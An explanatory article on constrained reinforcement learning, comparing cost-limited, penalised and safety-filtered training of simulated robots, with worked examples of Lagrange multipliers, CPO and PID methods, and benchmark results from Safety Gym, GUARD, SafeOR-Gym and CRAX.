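# Constrained against unconstrained reinforcement learning, and the case for enforcing safety separately from policy learning

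## What constrained, penalised and filtered training are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Because the agent is trained only to increase reward, it can learn any behaviour that does so, including behaviour that breaks equipment or hurts people. Constrained reinforcement learning changes the learning problem to prevent this. It measures unsafe events separately, as a cost, and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a limit. Another approach leaves the learning problem largely unchanged and places a separate component, a safety filter, between the agent and the world to block unsafe actions. How much either approach improves on ordinary training depends on which form of ordinary training it is compared with and how improvement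 is measured.

### A robot, a goal and some hazards

The example throughout is a robot from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI introduced in *Safety Gym* (2019). *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its Goal task in detail. A small robot drives around a flat arena towards a green circle, which moves somewhere else each time the robot reaches it. The floor has circular patches called hazards. The robot can drive straight across them, and the environment only records that it did. Other versions add fragile vases and solid pillars. The layout changes with every episode (one attempt at the task), so memorising a route does not help.

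At each time step the robot is in some state *s*, which includes its position and speed and the locations of the goal and the hazards, all read from simulated sensors. It takes an action *a*, which for the simplest robot is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The robot then receives a reward *r*, here a bonus for getting closer to the goal and another for reaching it. It chooses its actions using a policy π, usually a neural network that assigns each action a probability π(*a*|*s*). The return is the total reward over an episode. Training runs the policy many times and adjusts the network so that actions that tended to precede high returns become more probable. The reward does not depend on hazards, so if the shortest route to the goal crosses one, taking that route earns a higher return than going around.

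### The cost limit

The constrained version of the problem adds one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

The time step *t* runs from 0 to the last step of the episode, *T*, and *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. 𝔼 with the subscript π means the average over many episodes in which the agent follows policy π. The cost *c*ₜ is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at step *t*, such as standing in a hazard, and 0 otherwise. The designer picks the cost limit *d*. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost is at most *d*. Many papers also multiply the reward and cost at step *t* by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards and costs count for less. A problem may have several costs, each with its own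 limit.

A constrained reinforcement learning problem is formally called a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a control theory book about controllers that must minimise one quantity, such as delay, while keeping others within set limits.

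Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the designer sets the limit *d* at 25 unsafe steps. If the best policy for reward alone averages 10 unsafe steps, the limit changes nothing, but if it averages 60, the constraint is binding and training has to give up some return to meet it. Constrained training can be distinguished from ordinary training only when the constraint is binding, so researchers have to check that it is. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) ran an unconstrained algorithm on their tasks and found that the best unconstrained behaviour broke the limits.

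A limit on the average cost allows individual episodes to far exceed it. Nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 average 25 unsafe steps per episode, which meets a limit of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and a limit on the expected total cost is among the most popular. The strict ones require the cost to stay below a threshold at every step, with probability one. Another limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. That probability can never exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode, so limiting the average to 0.05 guarantees that at least 95% of episodes are clean, while a limit of 25 does not guarantee any clean episodes. At *d* = 0, the average limit and the every-step rule are equivalent in theory, because costs cannot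 be negative. In practice, a learning algorithm estimates its average cost from a sample of episodes, and a clean sample does not prove that the true average is zero.

Constraints that must hold at every step are hard for a policy to learn, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that designers often enforce them with safety filters outside the policy. This complicates comparison of the two approaches, because a constrained algorithm is usually designed to keep violations tolerable on average, while a filter is designed to prevent them entirely.

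### Five arrangements

The literature compares five ways of training and running the robot. They differ in which part of the system receives the safety information, and when.

| Arrangement | Safety information during training | Safety information in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | None reaches the learning algorithm | None |
| Fixed penalty, or episode ended on failure | Reaches the learning algorithm through the reward, after the event | None |
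| Constrained algorithm | Reaches the learning algorithm as a separate cost with a limit, after the event | None |
| Filter in the loop | The filter applies it before each action; the learning algorithm may or may not receive a signal | The filter applies it before each action |
| Filter added afterwards | None, unless the policy's own training had a penalty or a limit | The filter applies it before each action |

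Reward-only training is the simplest unconstrained baseline. Ray and colleagues ran two standard algorithms this way, with rewards that contained no information about the costs, to show that doing the task well does not by itself produce safe behaviour. The baseline suits that purpose, but it is a poor comparison for a safety method because the agent is not trained to avoid hazards.

With a fixed penalty, the designer subtracts a set amount *w* from the reward for each unsafe step, and the same algorithm then maximises *r* − *wc*, where *c* is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Choosing *w* is difficult. Suppose a short cut through a hazard earns a robot 4 more units of reward per episode but takes 50 unsafe steps. The break-even penalty is 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08, so the short cut is still worthwhile with a penalty of 0.05 but not with a penalty of 0.1. To calculate this, the designer would need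 to know what both routes earn, which is what training is meant to find out. Achiam and colleagues had this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. A penalty weight of 1 produced policies that pursued reward and took a very large number of unsafe steps. A weight of 5 produced policies that avoided unsafe steps but never learned to earn reward. The experiment shows that the results are sensitive to the weight, but it tested only 1, 5 and 50, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked.

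Ending the episode on failure discourages failure more indirectly, because the agent loses the reward it could have earned later. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained agents to balance a pendulum and stopped the episode as soon as it tilted too far. They also added 5 to the reward at every step to keep most rewards positive, because an agent whose rewards are mostly negative may learn to fail as fast as it can. Their simplest baseline had neither penalty nor filter, but on this task it still lost all its future reward when it failed. A reward-only robot in Safety Gym is also called "unconstrained", but it can stay in a hazard without losing any reward, so the two are quite different baselines.

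A constrained algorithm receives the cost as a separate signal, together with the limit *d*. OpenAI explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary training the designer fixes the fine at the start, whereas in constrained training the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate and the fine rises until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is usually called a Lagrange multiplier. Constrained Policy Optimization, introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, instead calculates a new penalty at each update as it looks for the best policy close to the current one whose estimated cost stays within the limit. They presented it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to keep the constraint nearly satisfied at every iteration. Their worst-case bound allows some overshoot, and allows more when the updates are larger.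 Both approaches learn from costs that the robot has already incurred, so it has to enter some hazards to find out what they cost. Once training ends, the policy's actions go to the motors unchecked.

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Engineers also call this run-time assurance, and they call the filter a shield when they compute it from a finite model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI in 2018) brought the shield into reinforcement learning. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and correct only unsafe choices. It has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. In both positions the shield is active during learning and in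 use, which makes it a filter in the loop.

Shielding requires someone to specify what counts as unsafe and supply at least a rough model of the environment before the agent takes its first step. For small environments, software can now do much of this. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent on a slippery grid has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. A program derives the model from the environment and computes the shield once, before training. The model can't be derived this way for a robot among real people. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues also point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that the protection lasts only while the shield is in place.

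Designers who train with a filter differ over what data to give the learning algorithm. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish three ways of recording what happens when the filter overrides a robot's action, such as driving into a hazard. The training data can contain the robot's original action without a penalty, the original action with a penalty, or the corrected action. The choice matters because a policy that is never penalised for unsafe actions may come to rely on the corrections. Hamilton and colleagues therefore tested every agent with the filter on and with it off. A policy that does well with the filter but badly without it shows filter dependence.

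A filter added after training acts on a finished policy. That policy may have come from any kind of training, but in the simplest case it learned from reward alone and never had an action blocked. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a problem reported in earlier studies of control systems, in which a policy that does not account for the filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. The robot drives towards the hazard on its usual short cut, the filter stops it at the edge, and this repeats, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, likewise attribute losses in performance and robustness to this separation of controller and filter, and they study ways of including the filter in training so that the controller can learn to account for it.

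### Four meanings of "advantage"

A claim that one arrangement beats another can mean that the finished policy commits fewer violations in use, that the agent commits fewer violations while learning, that it achieves a higher return at equal safety, or that it reaches the same standard in fewer training steps.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the first three of these with the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark studies look only at the return and cost of the final policy, which can be much safer than the robot was during training. Suppose the robot trains for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps under a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. It averages 100 unsafe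 steps in the first 2,000 episodes and 25 in the remaining 8,000. The final policy meets the limit, but the robot has spent 400,000 of its 10 million training steps in hazards, a cost rate of 0.04, or 40 unsafe steps per episode. That rate would be the most important number in the study if the robot trained on a factory floor, but it would not matter if all the training took place in a simulator.

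If the same robot trains and operates with a filter based on a correct model, it takes no unsafe steps in training or in use. But if the filter keeps a wide margin around every hazard, the robot makes detours and might collect a return of 15 where the constrained robot collects 20. The filtered robot then performs worse, but the two are not equally safe, because the constrained robot was allowed to spend 25 steps per episode in hazards. A fair comparison of returns would first require tightening the constrained robot's limit or narrowing the filter's margin until the two were about equally safe.

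A fixed penalty can produce a policy that matches the constrained algorithm's, with the same return of 20 and the same 25 unsafe steps, and still need more training steps. If the designer needed five full runs to find the right weight, the penalty took 50,000 episodes against the constrained algorithm's 10,000, and the agent entered hazards in all five runs. The constrained algorithm also has settings, and the runs used to choose them should be counted too. The comparison should cover several seeds, the random starting points of training runs, because one lucky run can make any method look fast. Hamilton and colleagues used ten seeds.

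Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Between two agents that keep it after equal training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. This rule doesn't rank the filtered robot against the constrained one, because one has the lower cost rate and the other has the higher return. Which is preferable depends on where the training takes place and how serious a collision would be there.

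## When a constraint can beat an ordinary reward, in theory

Suppose the robot has only two routes to the goal. Route A goes through a hazard and earns a reward of 10 per episode, with 50 unsafe steps. Route B goes around the hazard and earns 6, with no unsafe steps. If the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, always taking A exceeds it and always taking B uses none of it. The best policy is to choose A or B with equal probability at the start of each episode, which gives an average reward of 8 and an average of exactly 25 unsafe steps.

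A fixed penalty does not single out this policy. Route A earns 4 more than route B for 50 unsafe steps, so the break-even penalty is again 0.08 per unsafe step. Below that penalty the best policy takes A in every episode, and above it the best policy takes B. At exactly 0.08, both routes and every mixture of them earn the same penalised reward, so the even split is no better than the rest. If route A had only 20 unsafe steps, the constraint would not bind and would bring no gain.

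### The Lagrangian and the right penalty

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to fold the limit into the objective. Write *J*(π) for the average return of policy π and *J*ᶜ(π) for its average total cost. For any penalty weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^{c}(\pi) - d\big)$$

The Lagrangian subtracts λ for each unit of cost over the limit and adds λ for each unit under it. The term λ*d* is the same for every policy, so for a fixed λ the policy that maximises the Lagrangian also maximises the ordinary penalised reward *r* − λ*c*.

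For any policy that stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the return. Its maximum over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best constrained return for any λ. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound. In the two-route example, A scores 10 − 25λ and B scores 6 + 25λ. The larger of the two starts at 10 when λ = 0, falls to 8 where the lines cross at λ = 0.08, and then rises. The minimum of 8 equals the coin-tossing policy's return.

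Strong duality holds when the lowest bound equals the best constrained return. Many optimisation problems lack this property, but Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that constrained reinforcement learning has it if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps costs strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

The proof works by mixing policies. A policy's return and cost both depend on how often the robot takes each action in each state, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are a weighted average of theirs. So on a graph of the best achievable return against the cost limit, the curve between any two points lies on or above the straight line that joins them. In the two-route example, the graph climbs in a straight line from 6 at a limit of 0 to 10 at a limit of 50, then stays flat. The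 slope of the climb is 0.08, the same as λ, because each additional unsafe step permitted raises the best achievable return by 0.08.

For the right λ, then, the constrained optimum is also an optimum of the penalised reward. A designer who knew λ in advance could often get the same result with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the advantage of a constrained algorithm is mainly that it finds λ. That can be a large advantage, because designers seldom know the right λ before training.

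The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can match the action probabilities of any policy. A discount factor γ of 0.99 therefore multiplies ε by 100. They argue that a sufficiently expressive network makes the error negligible, but acknowledge that most networks in the literature output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot, for example, put half its probability on swerving left and half on swerving right.

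Strong duality can also fail when the designer is unsure of the environment's dynamics and wants the policy to hold up in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability can take any value in a range. The best bound and the best return differ, and the difference disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

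### When the best policy has to randomise

Ties like the one at λ = 0.08 are the exception to the claim that a well-chosen penalty is enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three regions, R0, R1 and R2. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. The best policy chooses between its two options at random at every step, so it spends a third of its time in each region.

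An unconstrained version of the problem replaces the constraints with a reward of 1 for each step in R0 and adjustable rewards for R1 and R2. If both adjustable rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R0, the most the rules permit, and too little in at least one of the others. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent moves to that region and stays there. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward. No choice of these rewards singles out the right policy, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that weighted rewards cannot.

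They expect such cases to be common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy with no randomness, while constrained problems often have randomised solutions, for which they cite Altman's 1999 book. How much this matters depends on what other behaviour is available. Suppose the robot has a third route that clips the edge of the hazard and earns 8.5 at a cost of 25. With any penalty between 0.06 and 0.10, the robot now does best by taking that route every time, and the route beats the coin toss. A robot that steers continuously has many such intermediate routes, so a fixed penalty may get very close to the constrained optimum.

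### Finding the multiplier during training

A constrained algorithm of the Lagrangian type starts with a multiplier λ, usually zero, and repeats a short cycle. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates the average cost. It then raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, without letting it go negative:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J^{c}_k - d)\big)$$

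Here *k* counts the updates, *J*ᶜₖ is the estimated cost of the current policy, and η is a step size. The algorithm then improves the policy on the penalised reward *r* − λ*c* and repeats the cycle.

In the two-route example with η = 0.001, suppose the policy adapts fully to each new λ. Each time the robot takes A, its cost exceeds the limit by 25 and λ rises by 0.025. After four rounds λ is 0.1, which is above the break-even value, so the robot switches to B. That lowers λ to 0.075, and the robot switches back. From then on it alternates between the two routes, with an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 25, the same as with the coin toss. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot will take the same route every time, either A or B.

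Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, an agent that keeps updating λ satisfies the constraints in the long run and earns close to the optimal return, but its policy at any one moment may be far from optimal. They therefore give the policy λ as an extra input, train it across many values of λ, and keep updating λ after training ends. The robot could instead draw at random from all the policies it had during training, but storing them all is impractical for large networks.

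In practice a neural network takes many updates to adapt to a new λ, and this delay makes the cost overshoot. λ rises at every update while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and λ starts to fall. By the time λ is low enough for the robot to pursue reward again, the cost is rising back through the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated past error. They also point out that the convergence proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that the agent may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

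Raising η shortens the oscillations, but Stooke and colleagues found that a very high value threw the penalty between extremes and reduced the return. Their solution borrows the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) from engineering. At each update the algorithm computes three quantities:

- the current excess Δ = *J*ᶜ − *d*;
- the running sum *I* of past excesses, which cannot go below zero;
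- the rise ∂ in cost since the previous update, which counts as zero if the cost has fallen.

It then sets the multiplier directly:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

The designer chooses the three coefficients *K*. When *K*_P and *K*_D are zero, this is the ordinary multiplier update. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and damps the oscillation. The integral term removes any violation that persists. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even before the cost reaches the limit.

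For example, suppose the running sum is 75, the limit is 25 and the average cost rises from 30 to 40, so Δ is 15 and ∂ is 10. With *K*_I = 0.001 and the other two coefficients at 0.002, the multiplier is 0.030 + 0.075 + 0.020 = 0.125. If the cost then drops to 20, the sum falls to 70 and the multiplier to 0.060. The integral term alone would have given 0.075 and then 0.070. In the two-route problem, the ordinary update would have left the penalty below the break-even value of 0.08 during a serious violation and barely reduced it afterwards. With damping, a policy that gradually adjusts its probability of taking A can also settle at the randomised optimum of one half instead of circling around it.

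### What Constrained Policy Optimization guarantees

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to avoid the lag by computing the multiplier from scratch at every update. To do this, CPO must predict a new policy's constraint cost before the robot has tried that policy. It bases the prediction on the states that the current policy visits, so the prediction is reliable only if the new policy behaves similarly. The algorithm therefore searches within a trust region, the set of policies whose average divergence (a measure of how much the action probabilities differ) from the current policy is at most δ.

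If CPO solved this search exactly, the cost of the new policy would obey

$$J^{c}(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over again. The bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so with a limit of 25 the guarantee is empty unless ε is below about 0.05. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that never breaks the limit if training starts from a safe policy, but its steps can be very small when γ is close to 1.

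The practical version of CPO weakens the guarantee further. It uses linear approximations of the return and the cost around the current policy, estimated from a sample of episodes. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit, but the new policy may still exceed the limit if the estimate is wrong. When no update within the trust region satisfies the approximated constraint, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also recommend an extra safety margin. In most of their experiments, they added a term to the cost: a learned prediction of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. In those experiments, CPO mostly stayed closer to the limit during training than a Lagrangian method did, though Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods later did as well or better in Safety Gym.

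### What the limit leaves open

Even with perfect optimisation, the average may be the wrong thing to limit. A robot that works long shifts might have no unsafe steps in 99% of them but 2,500 in each of the remaining 1%. It averages 0.01 × 2,500 = 25 unsafe steps, the same as the robot that tosses a coin between routes A and B, although other measures distinguish the two.

| Quantity the designer could limit | Route A in half of episodes | 2,500 unsafe steps in 1% of episodes |
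|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 25 | 25 |
| Probability of a total above 25 | 50% | 1% |
| Average excess above 25 | 12.5 | 24.75 |
| Worst total in any episode | 50 | 2,500 |

The robot with rare disasters passes a rule that at most 5% of episodes may exceed 25, but the coin-tosser fails it. If the rule instead limits the average excess to 15, the coin-tosser passes and the robot with rare disasters fails. The first rule suits cases where any excess is equally bad, whatever its size, and the second suits cases where the harm grows with each step.

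A limit at every step can also allow rare disasters. One formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe caps the expected cost at each time step, again averaged over episodes. The robot with rare disasters is safe in 99% of episodes, so its expected cost at any step is at most 0.01. Only a rule that must hold with probability one, either at every step or for the episode's total, excludes rare disasters.

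A zero-violation rule largely removes the problem of finding λ. In the two-route example, the best permitted policy is always B, and every penalty above 0.08 leads to it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that an infinite penalty on every episode whose total cost exceeds the limit gives the best policy that never exceeds it. The multiplier method works poorly at a limit of zero. No policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails and the update can raise λ but never lower it. With a very large penalty, however, the agent may learn to avoid the hazard without learning the task, as Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot did at a weight of 5.

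### The dispute over fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should use constraints rather than fixed penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Some parts of their argument apply to reinforcement learning better than others.

They begin with a problem that no penalty can solve: choose *x* between 0 and π/2 to make cos *x* as small as possible while keeping sin *x* below a limit. Whatever the penalty weight, the penalised sum is smallest at one end of the range or the other, while the correct answer lies in between. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this failure because an agent can randomise. With a limit of 0.6, the correct answer gives a loss of 0.8, but choosing randomly between the two ends can meet the limit on average with an average loss of only 0.4. Such mixing closes the gap in Paternain and colleagues'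 proof. The remaining problem is that the two ends have the same penalised sum at the weight where mixing is optimal. The objection is stronger when the policy network cannot represent the mixture, or when the limit has to hold in every episode.

The second argument, which applies directly, is that constrained methods need less tuning. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to use half of its parameters. Searching for a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method needed one. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier method, 15 of them reached the target. The multiplier method's accuracy was 84%, compared with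 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight, but not that a well-chosen weight performs worse.

Their remaining argument is that a constraint makes designers more accountable, because anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. The argument applies even where the two methods would produce identical policies. However, a designer could get much of the same benefit by training with a penalty, publishing a limit and testing the policy against it.

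The case for penalties is partly practical. Penalties fit existing training software, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. They also recommend penalties for soft preferences, where no clear threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable.

Jiang and colleagues add the cost so far to the policy's input and apply the penalty only in episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough weight makes the optimal penalised policy satisfy a limit on the average cost, and that another weight suffices for a limit on the probability of exceeding the threshold. However, a policy that satisfies the limit can still earn less than the limit allows. In the two-route example, their formula gives a sufficient weight of 0.16. With that weight the robot always takes B and earns 6, while the constrained optimum earns 8. Jiang and colleagues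 also lower the weight during training to avoid overcautious policies, so their practical algorithm does not use a fixed penalty.

Constrained methods also need tuning. Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped multiplier to solve their cosine problem, because the plain update does not converge on it. Damping adds settings that the designer may have to retune for each new problem, and Ramirez and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to making constrained training routine.

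## Benchmark results for constrained algorithms and unconstrained baselines

Benchmarks test how constrained algorithms perform when a neural network has to learn the task and the costs at the same time. In benchmarks since 2019, constrained algorithms have generally incurred far less cost than a baseline trained on reward alone. How much return they give up, and how often they meet the cost limit, varies widely between benchmarks.

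### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues tested three robots (the simple robot of the running example, a small car and a four-legged walker) on three tasks, which were reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Each combination had two levels of difficulty, making 18 environments, all with a limit of 25 per episode. The unconstrained baselines were PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), two standard algorithms that restrict how far the policy can move in one update. Ray and colleagues compared them with a Lagrangian version of each and with CPO.

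The Lagrangian versions cut the cost sharply but gave up much of the return. CPO kept more of the return but often exceeded the cost limit, probably because of the approximations in its updates. Ray and colleagues scored every algorithm relative to plain PPO, which trains without the cost signal, so a large fall in cost shows that the robot responds to that signal when it is included, but not that a limit works better than a penalty.

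Two later suites widened the range of tasks. Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) offers navigation tasks and four safe learning methods, including CPO. *Safety-Gymnasium*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), extends Safety Gym and adds walking robots with speed limits. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a four-legged robot must stay below 2.62 metres per second. The return settled near 3,000, but the cost oscillated around the limit of 25, so a policy saved at any one moment may exceed it. They used the run to check their own simulator, and it had no unconstrained baseline.

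*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) assembled 72 combinations of robot, task and hazard. It built all seven safe methods on TRPO, its unconstrained baseline, with the same network and training procedure, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. It set the cost limit at zero, so a Lagrange multiplier could rise but never fall. The constrained algorithms incurred lower costs than TRPO but rarely reached zero violations.

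Lagrangian methods were generally the safest but lost a lot of return on complicated robots. CPO and a variant that projects each new policy back towards the constraint kept their return close to TRPO's but remained unsafe on complicated robots. Zhao and colleagues point out that Safety Gym showed the same pattern. They also tested two safety layers, which learn a model of the cost and use it to correct the policy's actions. In their overall summary, they describe the layers as better than the constrained algorithms at reducing cost, but the layers ranked last on safety in their comparison of four representative settings. The choice of robot may explain part of this conflict, because the layers did well on robot arms, where the Lagrangian methods struggled to get reward, and badly on a four-legged robot whose costs are harder to predict.

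GUARD divides each safe method's cost by TRPO's, so a method can appear safer even when its own cost rises. When GUARD replaced static hazards with ones that chase the robot, TRPO's cost rose steeply and the ratio fell for most of the safe methods. For example, if TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 30 and a safe method's cost rises from 5 to 9, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.3 although the safe method's cost has almost doubled.

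### Planning problems with a known optimum

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight constrained algorithms on nine industrial planning problems instead of robots. The problems included running power stations, managing stock and blending raw materials. The study had no unconstrained baseline. It compared the algorithms with the optimum from a conventional optimisation solver, which works from a full model of the problem and enforces every constraint. The results therefore show how far constrained algorithms fall short of the best permitted plan, but not what a constraint adds to ordinary reinforcement learning.

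In the main comparison, which covers eight settings, the algorithms kept average cost within the limit of 25 in only 22 of the 64 pairings of algorithm and setting. Eight of those 22 come from a single stock-management problem in which every algorithm had a cost of zero. A Lagrangian version of TRPO met the limit in five settings, the most of any algorithm. No algorithm met it on the blending problem or two production-scheduling problems, where the lowest costs were about 180 and 71.

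Ramanujam and colleagues attribute these failures to abrupt changes in cost and reward. A small change in an action can start a different production task or use up a material that a later step needs, which makes cost and reward jump. Algorithms that improve a policy in small steps along a gradient get little guidance from such jumps.

Policies could also meet the limit and still perform poorly. On the stock-management problem, the eight learned policies with zero cost had returns ranging from −14,387 to 7,599, against an optimum of 11,266. A textbook rule, which orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, earned 10,949, which is 44% more than the best of the eight.

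The costs in these problems also differ greatly from those in Safety Gym. In production scheduling, the simulator corrects an impossible order before carrying it out and adds a cost that grows with the size of the correction, so a cost of 71 does not mean 71 accidents. The designers of each environment set its costs, so the same limit of 25 can represent trivial harm in one environment and serious harm in another.

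### CRAX

CRAX is the most recent of these benchmarks and runs its physics on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the whole evaluation, which a single graphics processor can complete in two weeks, would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. They trained every algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and set the limit at 25 for all of them. The tasks include the familiar Goal task, an arm that must reach a target without touching hazards, a humanoid with a speed limit, and a six-legged robot that must walk with some of its feet off the ground.

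The reward-only baseline is plain PPO. Tomilin and colleagues count seven safe methods, but one of them simply subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1, so it is an unconstrained baseline with a fixed penalty. The other six handle the limit as follows:

- PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier during training, and PPO-PID does so with the three-term controller of Stooke and colleagues.
- P3O multiplies its penalty weight by 1.1 when the cost is above the limit and by 0.9 when it is below.
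- FOCOPS keeps each new policy close to the last one and uses a multiplier to bound its expected cost.
- CRPO has no multiplier. It takes a step to improve reward when the cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it is not.
- PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the policy's input and penalises the agent once the budget has run out.

An algorithm is "safe" on a task if its average cost is below 25, and it "wins" the task if it has the highest return among the safe algorithms. The table shows how many of the eight tasks at each level each algorithm was safe on, with its wins in brackets.

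| Algorithm | Level 1 (of 8) | Level 2 (of 8) | Level 3 (of 8) | All levels (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 (2) | 8 (0) | 8 (0) | 23 (2) |
| FOCOPS | 6 (1) | 7 (2) | 7 (3) | 20 (6) |
| PPO-PID | 8 (0) | 4 (0) | 7 (1) | 19 (1) |
| P3O | 5 (2) | 6 (3) | 6 (3) | 17 (8) |
| CRPO | 6 (1) | 5 (2) | 3 (0) | 14 (3) |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 7 (0) | 3 (0) | 2 (1) | 12 (1) |
| PPO-Sauté | 3 (1) | 2 (0) | 1 (0) | 6 (1) |
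| Plain PPO | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 3 (2) |

Constrained algorithms are clearly safer than plain PPO, but none of them dominates the others. Pass-or-fail scoring makes some of them look worse than they are. Excluding PPO-Sauté, the constrained algorithms exceeded the cost limit 27 times in 120, but in 20 of those cases the average cost was below 27, and the highest was 36.3. When plain PPO exceeded the limit, its average cost ranged from 36.7 to 1,245. Small differences in cost also affect which algorithm wins. On the hardest arm task, CRPO earned a reward of 140.0, but its cost, which rounds to 25.0, counted as unsafe, so FOCOPS won with a reward of 125.4 at a cost of 24.2.

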